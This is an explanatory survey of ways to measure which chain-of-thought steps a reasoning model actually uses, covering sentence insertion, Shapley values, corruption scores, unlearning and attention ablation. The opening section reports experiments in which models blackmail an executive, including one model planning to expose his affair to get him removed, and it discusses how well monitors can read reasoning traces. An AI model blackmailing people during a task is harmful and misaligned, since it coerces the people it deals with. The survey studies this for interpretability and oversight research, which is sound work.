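Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, with reductions of up to 100% for some targets, though that maximum is a poor guide to the typical effect. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose positions at random.

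They also looked at what happened immediately after each insertion, using only the 128 characters on either side. The table gives the share of insertions that the model ignored and the share after which it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence and carried on as before. The last two columns come from repeating this on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
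|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled on-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as on-policy ones. But this can't be the main reason off-policy sentences barely moved the blackmail rate, because they changed the immediate plan in 62–65% of cases, almost as often as on-policy sentences did. Either the new plans didn't last, which would be the returning-idea problem again, or they didn't lead away from blackmail. One of the paper's examples fits the second explanation, because the new plan still used the executive's affair against him. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this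 really the right approach?", the model stopped thinking about his passcode and considered exposing the affair to others so that the company would remove him.

In mathematics the pattern partly reverses. Models ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. On-policy sentences still scored highest for the strength of their immediate effect, at 3.84 on a 0–5 scale compared with 3.49–3.59 for the others. So the advantage of on-policy edits is clear for decisions like blackmail but doubtful for mathematics, which most studies of step importance use.

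### Why a model might reject inserted text

In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model may ignore inserted text because it treats the text as not its own or as not relevant. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides evidence that models do distinguish their own text from other models' text. Five chat models answered the same 20 questions and read one another's answers. Every model was more certain of each next token when reading its own answer than when reading another model's. The difference was almost absent in models with 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats of entropy (a measure of uncertainty) at around 70 billion.

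However, a model can be less certain after unfamiliar text without ignoring it. The table also suggests that a sentence's relevance matters more than which model wrote it. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored sentences from its own traces in other contexts as often as it ignored another model's sentences.

Other experiments show models correcting inserted text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) changed traces from nine open reasoning models at five points and let each model continue from its own altered trace. Some changes added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and others replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time. One model, given a passage about slavery in the middle of a number puzzle, wrote that its problem was about a two-digit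 number and returned to the puzzle. The same model questioned a correct step because another model had written it, then accepted the step.

Expressions of doubt became much more common right after an insertion and returned to their usual level, about 15% of sentences, within roughly five sentences. The final answers seemed unaffected by the inserted text, but the model had to write more to deal with it. Inserted Wikipedia paragraphs made traces at least 53% longer on average in every model.

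This robustness is partly because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had solved. Models also seem to recover less well when the inserted text comes first and they have no earlier reasoning of their own to return to. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) opens the trace with an unhelpful thought, and von Recum and colleagues cite work in which models struggled to recover from misleading openings.

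The least conspicuous edit lowered accuracy the most consistently. Another model paraphrased the whole trace up to the chosen point, keeping its content but making its style more assertive. The reasoning models then continued in that style, and the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 8%. Seven of the nine models wrote traces 22–62% shorter. An off-policy edit can therefore have a lasting effect through its tone, even when the experimenter meant to leave the reasoning unchanged.

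### Does an on-policy edit change only the intended sentence?

Two rollouts from the same prefix start from the same state, even if only one goes on to express doubt, whereas a person who says "I'm not sure" may have been hesitating already. If the researcher keeps only the sentence of doubt and resamples everything after it, that sentence is the only difference between the texts being compared.

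But a sentence has properties besides the one the researcher selected it for. In one of the paper's examples, the model wonders whether someone else might have the executive's passcode, then drops the idea after the on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative". When the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is inserted elsewhere, the model carries on as before. Both sentences express doubt, but only the first is about a specific guess. Some of the advantage of on-policy sentences may come from being specific, which a careful human writer could match.

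To test whether an inserted sentence only needs to be probable, Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write sentences while it could see how likely the model was to produce them. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, which makes it less plausible that off-policy edits fail because their wording is unlikely. A lack of specificity could still explain the failure, because a vague sentence such as "But I'm not sure" can be quite probable.

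The choice of positions can also bias the comparison. Many of the model's samples will express doubt at positions where its plan could easily change, but there may be no such samples where the plan is firm. If only positions with a suitable sample count, the on-policy results come mostly from places where the plan could easily change. Handwritten sentences can be inserted anywhere, including places where nothing would have changed the outcome. Testing at random positions doesn't solve this, because a suitable sample still has to exist there. A fair comparison would test every type of sentence at the same positions.

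The same limit rules out on-policy edits for some questions. If a model miscounts the remaining days of March once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher would need about 10,000 samples to get one natural example of "27 remain". The researcher has to write that mistake in to find out whether the model would notice it.

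## Which steps can be deleted or corrupted without changing the answer?

A simple way to test a step is to delete it, keep the rest of the trace and force an answer. This fails when a trace contains the same result twice. In the date example, steps 4 and 6 both give 109. Suppose forced answers are right 95% of the time when the text contains at least one of these steps, and 10% of the time when it contains neither. Each step then scores zero because deleting it alone doesn't change accuracy, but deleting both would lower accuracy by 85 percentage points.

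### Splitting credit between steps that repeat each other

Game theory has a standard way to divide credit in such cases, called the Shapley value. Start with none of the steps, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much each one raises the chance of a right answer when it goes in. Then average over all possible orders. If step 4 goes in before step 6, it gets 0.85 and step 6 gets nothing. In the opposite order, step 6 gets the 0.85. Each therefore ends up with half, or 0.425. For a trace of $n$ steps,

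$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(B_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of steps that go in before step $i$, and $v(S)$ is the chance of a right answer when the text contains only the steps in $S$. The values of all the steps add up to the difference between having the complete trace and having none of it.

A low Shapley value can still understate how much a step's content matters. If the model wrote 109 in five interchangeable sentences, each sentence would get 0.17, even though 109 would matter as much as before.

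The bigger problem is the amount of computation. A trace of 144 sentences has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, and the exact value depends on all of them. Sampling random orders makes the calculation possible. A hundred orders would give each duplicate in the example a standard error of about 0.04, but would still take roughly 14,000 evaluations, a hundred times as many as deleting each sentence once. Most of those evaluations would also use texts that no model would write, such as a trace that adds up the months without having listed them.

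Researchers have mostly dealt with this by comparing fewer things. *CoMAT* (2024) averages over all orders, but for a prompting method that uses the same fixed series of steps for every question. *SalaMAnder* (2025) samples, and treats whole mathematical expressions as units instead of single tokens. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea to the reasoning steps that a model learns from in training. It first looks for the influential training examples, then divides credit only among the steps inside them, and still has to estimate the values.

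### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, replace the huge number of possible contexts with two. They cut the trace just after a sentence $s$, force an answer, and record the probability of $y^*$, the answer that the complete trace led to. They do this again with a corrupted version of the sentence, $s'$, in which they shift the numbers by between one and three. (If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it instead.) Then they repeat both measurements after shifting the numbers in all the earlier sentences as well. If $C$ is the original context and $C'$ the corrupted one, the two effects are

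$$\text{ATE}_{nec} = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s'),$$

$$\text{ATE}_{suf} = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s').$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term from statistics. The first effect shows whether the model needs the sentence when everything before it is in order, and the second whether the sentence can lead to the answer when the context gives little support. The True-Thinking Score is the average of their sizes:

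$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{ATE}_{nec}| + |\text{ATE}_{suf}|\big).$$

Suppose that $y^*$ has a probability of 0.98 after the original sentence and 0.97 after the corrupted one. The effect is only 0.01, so the sentence would look unimportant in a test of necessity alone. But if the earlier numbers are wrong too, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10, an effect of 0.50. The score averages the two effects, giving (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. Step 6 of the date example might behave like this, because it reaches 109 without using the month count.

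The score ignores the sign of each effect, so a sentence that misleads the model counts as much as one that helps it. It also treats duplicates differently. The context contains only earlier sentences, so step 4 is scored before step 6 exists and can score high on both halves, while step 6 can score high only on the second. This difference is reasonable if we want to find the sentence that first made the answer available.

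### How much of a trace is decorative?

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it looks useful but has very little effect on the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had a smaller share. Scores were also very uneven. In the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Low-scoring steps, most of them calculations, were mixed in with high-scoring ones throughout the traces.

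These shares probably overstate how much of the text a model could do without. The model is forced to answer immediately after the sentence being scored, so the score misses any effect that sentence has through later steps. Step 13 in the problem about the number 66666, which led the model toward the right answer but contained no arithmetic, could easily count as decorative. The same limitation may explain why later sentences scored higher on average, since they are closer to where the answer appears.

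Another problem is that the procedure changes only numbers in the context, which can leave the answer intact. In one of the paper's examples, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Corrupting the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the context was also corrupted. But "cot *x*" has no numbers, so the corrupted context still contained the finished answer, even though the second half of the score is meant to remove the support of earlier steps. The check may well have had no effect on the answer, but this test would have given the same result for almost any sentence at that point.

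### Shortening traces with the score

If low-scoring steps don't affect the answer, deleting them should do little harm. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's MATH traces by score, removed a growing share of them, and asked the model to answer from the rest. Removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps reduced it quickly. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% also reduced accuracy somewhat.

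The two curves show that the ranking contains information, but removing the highest-scoring steps first is an easy baseline to beat, and removing steps at random would be a harder one. The high-scoring steps also probably include the sentences that state the answer, and a model can copy the answer from a single sentence no matter how much of the reasoning is missing.

They also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of these halved traces. The abstract claims that this cut the model's reasoning by 66%, but the results table shows a drop of only a third on MATH, from 732 to 488 tokens. The 66% may come from the new length, which is about 67% of the old one. Accuracy stayed at 88%. On GSM8K, the traces shrank by a fifth, from 349 to 279 tokens, and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. Training instead on concise traces that the model wrote after seeing concise examples produced nearly the same length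 on MATH (496 tokens) but lowered accuracy to 79%, so the choice of which steps to remove does seem to help.

Pruning also changes the importance of the steps that remain. Chen and colleagues measured this on ten questions by replacing a step with an incompatible one, letting the model continue, and checking how consistently this made a correct answer wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average step scored 0.41 in the original traces and 0.88 after pruning. They conclude that the original traces contained many dispensable steps. Removing low-scoring steps raises the average, but pruning can also raise the scores of the steps that remain. If a trace gives the same result twice and we delete one copy, the other becomes necessary, so its score rises even though its wording hasn't changed.

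### Making a model use a step, or ignore it

Zhao and colleagues also tried to control whether a model uses a step. They averaged the activations at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9, subtracted the average for steps that scored zero, and used the difference as a steering vector. They added this vector to the activations of a corrupted step that the model had ignored. If the model then gave a wrong answer, they concluded that it had started to use the step. For corrupted steps that had led the model to a wrong answer, they subtracted the vector and checked whether the model gave the right answer again.

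With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adding the vector turned 50–56% of right answers wrong across three datasets, compared with 2–4% for a random vector of the same length. Subtracting it repaired 54–69% of wrong answers, but subtracting a random vector repaired 21–30%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME, the vector repaired 91% and a random vector repaired 77%. Almost any disturbance of a corrupted step seems to make a model less likely to follow it, so the repairs are weaker evidence about this particular vector than the errors it caused. All these figures come from whichever layer of the model worked best. The vector had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where increasing attention to the step worked better on one dataset.

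A wrong answer is also an imperfect sign that the model used the step, because the test counts any wrong answer, not only the one that the corrupted step implies. Another experiment avoids this problem. It used cases in which errors earlier in the trace misled the model despite a later, correct check. Adding the vector to the check recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases, which damage to the model's reasoning would be unlikely to do. At least some checks are therefore idle because the model doesn't use content that it could have used.

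### Searching for a small set of steps that suffices

Deleting steps in groups avoids the problem of duplicates. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues do this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, partly because removing one step at a time often had no measurable effect. For each trace, they look for a core, a set of steps that still leads to the correct answer and from which no further step can be removed without losing that answer. They delete steps rather than replace them because replacing many at once would add new text with its own effects.

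A core has to pass two tests. Its sufficiency is the share of five forced answers that are correct when the model sees only those steps, and it has to be at least 0.8. On its own, this would allow a core that consists of "The answer is 109". The second test therefore measures attainability, or how naturally the remaining text follows from the question. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is higher the more a text surprises the model. Write $\text{PPL}_{\text{rest}}$ for the perplexity of the remaining steps after the question, $\text{PPL}_{\text{full}}$ for that of the complete trace and $\text{PPL}_{\text{direct}}$ for that of the correct answer stated immediately. Then

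$$\text{Attainability} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{direct}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{direct}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{full}}}.$$

Attainability is 1 for text as natural as the original trace and 0 for text as surprising as an immediate answer. If the perplexities are 1.5 for the original trace, 6 for the immediate answer and 2.2 for the remaining steps, attainability is (6 − 2.2)/(6 − 1.5), or about 0.84. The threshold is again 0.8.

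Before the search, the researchers discard questions that the model can answer without reasoning. They also delete every sentence that states the answer or is enough by itself to produce it, then keep only the shortest beginning of the trace that passes both tests. In the date example, steps 4 and 6 would be deleted, and the model would have to do the final addition while answering. If it couldn't, the researchers would exclude the whole trace. The cores therefore come from traces in which the model can still reach the answer after these deletions.

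Testing every subset is impossible, so the search uses the influence of one step on a later one as a guide:

$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\rVert_F.$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability of a token in the later step, and $E_{s_i}$ contains the vectors that represent the earlier step at the model's input. The formula measures how strongly the probabilities in the later step would respond to a tiny change in those vectors. The search then has two stages:

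1. Start from the last step and add the earlier steps with the most influence on it, then the steps that influence those, and so on. Keep the smallest such collection that passes both tests.
2. Try to remove the remaining steps one at a time, beginning with the least influential. If the rest still passes, leave the step out. Otherwise put it back and try it again later. Stop when no remaining step can go.

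The table shows the average size of the core as a percentage of the sufficient beginning, not of the complete trace. HARP is a set of competition math problems. The "random" columns come from a search that tried the removals in random order.

| Model | HARP, influence | HARP, random | MATH-500, influence | MATH-500, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
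| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 18.0 | 21.8 |

About three quarters of the steps can be deleted without changing the answer, and the order of removal makes little difference. Using influence scores to choose the order left a smaller core of remaining steps than random removal in nine of the ten comparisons, by two to four percentage points. Random removal left the smaller core in the tenth. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the traces and ranked the steps, the cores were always larger than with random removal, at 31–43%.

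Different orders of removal may leave different steps even though the sizes are so similar. A trace has a single core only if every order leaves the same steps. Otherwise it has many, and whether a step counts as important depends partly on when the search tried it. Running the random search several times on the same trace and comparing the steps that remain would settle this.

The cores are probably also a little too small. With five forced answers, a set of steps that gives the right answer only 60% of the time still has a 34% chance of getting at least four right. The search tries many removals and keeps each one that passes, so some will have passed by luck.

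### Changing the model instead of the text

A model can often recover a deleted result from the rest of the trace. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore changed the model instead of the text. They trained it further until it became unlikely to write a particular step, then asked it the question again without any chain of thought. If the answer changed, they concluded that the step reflected knowledge the model had used.

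This is informative only if the training removed the step and little else. Zaman and Srivastava, who used the same method, give the formula for the first condition:

$$E = \frac{p_M(r) - p_{M^*}(r)}{p_M(r)},$$

where $p_M(r)$ is the probability of the step under the original model, adjusted for length, and $p_{M^*}(r)$ is the same probability after unlearning. A fall from 0.5 to 0.05 gives an efficacy of 0.9. The second condition, specificity, is the share of other questions on which the model's answer stays the same. Tutek and colleagues report good efficacy and largely unchanged specificity, and scores on the MMLU exam questions hardly moved either.

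Li and colleagues object that a step in a mathematical solution often depends on earlier results, which are missing when the model answers without reasoning. Their Interventional Step Credit keeps them. To score step $n$, they cut the trace just before it, giving a prefix $h_n$, and force an answer $a_n$. They then train a copy of the model to be less likely to write step $n$ after that prefix, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other traces. The credit is the change in confidence in the same answer:

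$$c_n = \big|\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}\big|,$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of $a_n$ after the prefix $h_n$, first under the original model and then under the altered copy.

Neither measurement includes the step itself. The idea is that after reading the prefix, the model already anticipates the next step and may use it when forced to answer, so suppressing the step should also suppress that use. The score therefore measures something slightly different from the effect of the written sentence, and it is based on the model's guess at that point, which may differ from its final answer. Because the score uses logarithms, a one-token answer whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45 gives the same credit, 0.69, as one whose probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

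Three checks support the method. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces, accuracy stayed higher than when they ranked steps by attention or by the model's uncertainty, especially when they deleted a large share of the steps. They always hid the step that stated the final answer. In 100 other traces, unlearning a high-credit step changed the forced answer much more often than unlearning a low-credit one. This check is partly circular, because high credit already means that unlearning the step changed the model's confidence in its answer. Unlearning either kind of step left accuracy about the same on 25 unrelated problems, so high-credit steps don't seem to be the ones whose removal does the most general damage.

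It is harder to know what the training removed. If a researcher unlearns step 3 of the date example, "April adds 30 and May adds 31", the model may lose only that wording and still add the right numbers, so the step gets too little credit. Or the model may assign less probability to the correct month lengths, which would affect more than this step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how effective and selective the unlearning is. The method also requires separate training for each step. They scored the steps in 1,000 traces per model this way, labeled the top 40% as important, and trained a separate language model to predict the labels.

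Unlearning steps takes more work than simply perturbing them, and it brought a modest gain in shortening traces. The model trained using perturbation was about as accurate as the one trained using unlearning but wrote longer responses. A combined score for accuracy and length was 0.80 with perturbation and 0.90 with unlearning.

### When an inserted error reaches the answer

Most of the measures above make the model answer without further reasoning, but Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, let it keep reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong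 option was correct.

They sorted the outcomes into three groups. The model could silently bypass the error, correct it openly, or propagate it to a wrong answer.

| Model and questions | Accuracy without errors | Bypassed | Corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
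| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BBH | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

The split between bypassing and correcting is unreliable. A language model made most of these judgments, and rewording its instructions changed the share of bypassed errors in the remaining cases from 4% to 89%. The last column is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether the final answer was wrong, but two human annotators found that automatic scoring had marked some correct BBH answers as wrong. In a random sample, they found a 24% share of propagated errors for BBH, compared with 44% using the automatic labels. The BBH share was still higher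 than the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for GSM8K.

Jia and Mu conclude that models follow their written reasoning more closely on tasks that are hard for them. Their best evidence compares subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options and the inserted errors are of the same types. Gemma propagated 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in questions about global facts.

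Their claim that difficulty matters far more than the type of error is weaker. To separate the two effects, they tested both types of error on an easy task and a hard one, BBH's multistep arithmetic.

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

A statistical model of all 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the variation it could explain to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. But on the hard task, changing the type of error made a difference of 46 percentage points, while for false claims, moving from the easy task to the hard one made a difference of only 12 points. The type looks unimportant in the overall figure because the cell where it matters most contains just 939 continuations. On two other BBH tasks, counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions, Gemma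 propagated less than 20% of numerical errors. An error seems to spread when it damages something the model needs and can't easily work out again, which is more likely on harder tasks.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B doesn't fit a simple rule about difficulty either. It got only a fifth of the BBH questions right, yet propagated fewer errors there than Gemma did on MMLU. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to check its work, but it was trained to imitate R1, so it would have had to copy the habit from R1.

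Earlier errors also led to wrong answers more often, which is the opposite of the trend in the True-Thinking Score. Errors a quarter of the way through a trace led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. An early error can spread through more later steps, and a test can detect this only if it lets the model write those steps.

Steering also gave different results. Jia and Mu added a vector associated with propagated errors while the model wrote its continuation, and none of 726 bypassed errors became propagated ones. A combination of eight vectors stopped about a quarter of the propagated errors at the strongest setting. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier experiment, which altered the model's activations on the corrupted step and then forced an answer. A model that can keep writing has many more chances to return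 to the reasoning it would have written anyway.

The researchers conclude that on easy tasks the trace "carries no signal" for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. Their experiment doesn't establish this. If Gemma reads "27 remain" in the date example, works out from the question that the number should be 28 and continues correctly, it has ignored the wrong number. But it may still use the number in the trace when the trace correctly says 28.

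## Which earlier steps does a given step depend on?

In the date example, step 4 takes its numbers from steps 2 and 3, while step 6 starts again from the question. A test that measures only the answer can't show this difference. Resampling can show it by counting how often a later sentence reappears in new rollouts, but this takes about 30 million tokens for one trace. Studying how the model reads the original trace takes much less compute.

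### Heads that look back at a few sentences

A language model moves information between tokens through attention. At each token, an attention head assigns every token so far a weight, where the weights add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of what those tokens contain. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*, has 1,920 heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers.

Bogdan and colleagues suspected that the model looks back most at the sentences that matter, and searched for heads that concentrate on a few of them. They scored each head as follows:

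1. Average the attention weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences. This gives one number for how strongly each sentence attends to each earlier one.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from sentences at least four places later. This leaves out close neighbors.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of these averages, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate the rest.

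For averages $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with mean $\bar{a}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

In a trace of 100 sentences, the kurtosis of a head's attention across sentences is about 98 if one sentence receives more attention than the other 99 and those 99 all receive the same amount. It is about 8 if ten sentences share the extra attention equally, and 1 if fifty do. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the amount of extra attention, so a head that only slightly favors one sentence can score as high as a head that attends to almost nothing else.

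Receiver heads are the heads with the highest scores averaged over all traces. Heads that scored high on half of the problems tended to score high on the other half too (a correlation of 0.67), so the score depends largely on the head rather than the particular problem. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences (an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads). But the correlation was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

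Position in the trace probably explains some of it. Late in a trace, the same total attention is spread over more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But late sentences are also close to everything that follows them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues describe both effects and found no sign that they invalidate the results, but their only correction was to skip pairs fewer than four sentences apart.

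The number of heads is also a free choice. They used the top 16 for most analyses, 32 for the trace about 66666, and 64 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B because the differences were clearer that way. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses 28 heads to choose which sentences to delete from a trace, so that other models learn less by imitating it.

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether training for reasoning produces receiver heads by running the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. The same comparison for Llama-8B showed no difference, and they call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The reasoning model had also written these traces itself, which confounds the comparison with the base model.

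### Switching the heads off

A more direct test is ablation, or switching heads off. Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 16 times on each of 32 MATH problems, where its normal accuracy was 64.1%. Switching off 128 receiver heads made no significant difference. With 256 off, accuracy fell to 48.8%, compared with 52.7% when they switched off the same number of other heads from the same layers, a gap well within the margin of error. With 512 off, accuracy was 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for the other heads, a statistically significant gap.

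The result suggests that heads with high kurtosis matter somewhat more for solving these problems. But 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's heads and 32 times as many as the 16 used to compute most of the sentence scores, so the test provides little evidence about those 16.

The size of the effect may also depend on how the heads are switched off, which the description of this test doesn't specify. Setting a head's output to zero removes a constant part that later layers may need, while replacing the output with its average keeps that part. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), replacing the outputs of either of two different groups of heads with their averages lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the groups. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares switching off GPT-2's heads before and after the layer mixes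 their outputs. Only switching them off before the mixing removes the intended head, and the two sets of effects had a correlation of just 0.057.

Even a perfect ablation would test the heads and not the sentences, because it removes a head's attention to every sentence at once. Attention weights don't settle the matter either. Wei and colleagues write the output of a head as

$$\sum_i p_i v_i,$$

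where $p_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector that the token contributes. A token with a weight of 0.9 has little effect if its vector is close to zero or if later layers don't use the result. A token with a small weight can matter a great deal if it supplies the one number that a calculation needs.

### Blocking attention to one step

Attention suppression tests a sentence by intervening on it. Bogdan and colleagues stop all later tokens from attending to the sentence, in every layer and head, and run the model over the otherwise unchanged trace. They then measure how much the model's prediction for each later token has changed. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses such scores to weight steps when making a reasoning model smaller, writes the effect of step $k$ on the rest of the trace as

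$$\frac{1}{T - b_k} \sum_{t = b_k + 1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(p_t \parallel \tilde{p}_t^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $b_k$ is the last token of step $k$, and $T$ is the last token of the trace. The model's normal prediction for token $t$ is $p_t$, and its prediction with step $k$ blocked is $\tilde{p}_t^{(k)}$. To find links between particular steps, Bogdan and colleagues average over each later sentence separately, which gives a matrix with one number for every pair of sentences.

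The model doesn't have to generate new text, so it can process the whole trace in one pass. A trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens requires one pass per sentence, plus one normal run for comparison. The total is about 600,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the estimate for resampling.

According to the paper, the average is over the logarithms of the divergences. Wei and colleagues note that the published code averages the divergences themselves, and this choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that blocking a step changes the prediction for one number in a ten-token sentence by 2 nats and the predictions for the other nine tokens by 0.001 nats each. The ordinary average is 0.2 nats, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.002. A second sentence in which every token changes by 0.01 nats gets 0.01 either way, so it ranks well below the first sentence under the ordinary average but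 above it under the logarithmic one. A calculation often needs only one number from an earlier step, so the ordinary average seems better at finding such links.

Bogdan and colleagues aim to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another by keeping the text in between the same. But the model's activations on that text can change. If no later step can attend to step 2, the model also processes step 3 differently, and step 4 then draws on those altered activations. *CASE* (2026) analyzes a narrower block, in which only the answer's tokens lose access to an instruction. Attention is the only route between token positions, so the instruction can then affect the answer only through the reasoning in between. Blocking only step 4's attention to step 2 would isolate the direct link in the same way. The effect might be small, though, because the activations at step 3 may already contain the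 28.

### What blocking attention assumes

One of the method's two assumptions is that predictions for single tokens reflect what a sentence means. But if blocking a step makes the model more likely to write "thus" where it wrote "so", the divergence rises even though the meaning is the same.

The other assumption is that blocking doesn't push the model into states it never normally enters. In ordinary use, a model never has to continue a text while one earlier sentence is inaccessible. Some of the change in its predictions may come from this unfamiliar gap rather than from losing the sentence's content. Bogdan and colleagues list this among their limitations. They also compared the scores with results from resampling, which needs neither assumption, and found a weak positive correlation.

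Deleting the sentence instead causes different problems because it shifts the position of every later token. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) compares blocking text with deleting it on 325 samples. It measures synergy, the information that two texts provide about a third only when read together. Blocking reversed the sign of this measure in 59% of samples, mainly because the blocked text still took up space in the sequence while the texts used for comparison were shorter. Attention suppression avoids this mismatch because both of its runs contain the full trace. For conversations with several turns, *Information Dynamics* recommends blocking over deletion. Neither intervention is always right, so a link that appears under only one of them deserves some suspicion.

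### Links in two kinds of arithmetic

In the trace about 66666, the model first gets 20 bits, then 19, and tries to explain the difference. Bogdan and colleagues highlight five links in the attention-suppression matrix:

| Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|
| 12: consider converting the number or checking for a leading zero | 43: state that the new result is 19 bits |
| 12: the same step | 66: suggest that leading zeros don't count |
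| 43: state that the new result is 19 bits | 65: ask why there is a difference |
| 32: finish the sum and get 419,430 | 46: decide to check the calculations |
| 32: the same step | 59: confirm the sum |

These five links make sense, but the trace has about 2,700 pairs of steps, and a careful reader could have proposed most of the five from the text alone. The absence of steps 8 and 11 is more surprising, since both contain the 20-bit figure that conflicts with 19. Duplication is probably the reason again, because the model can still read the 20 in step 11 when step 8 is blocked.

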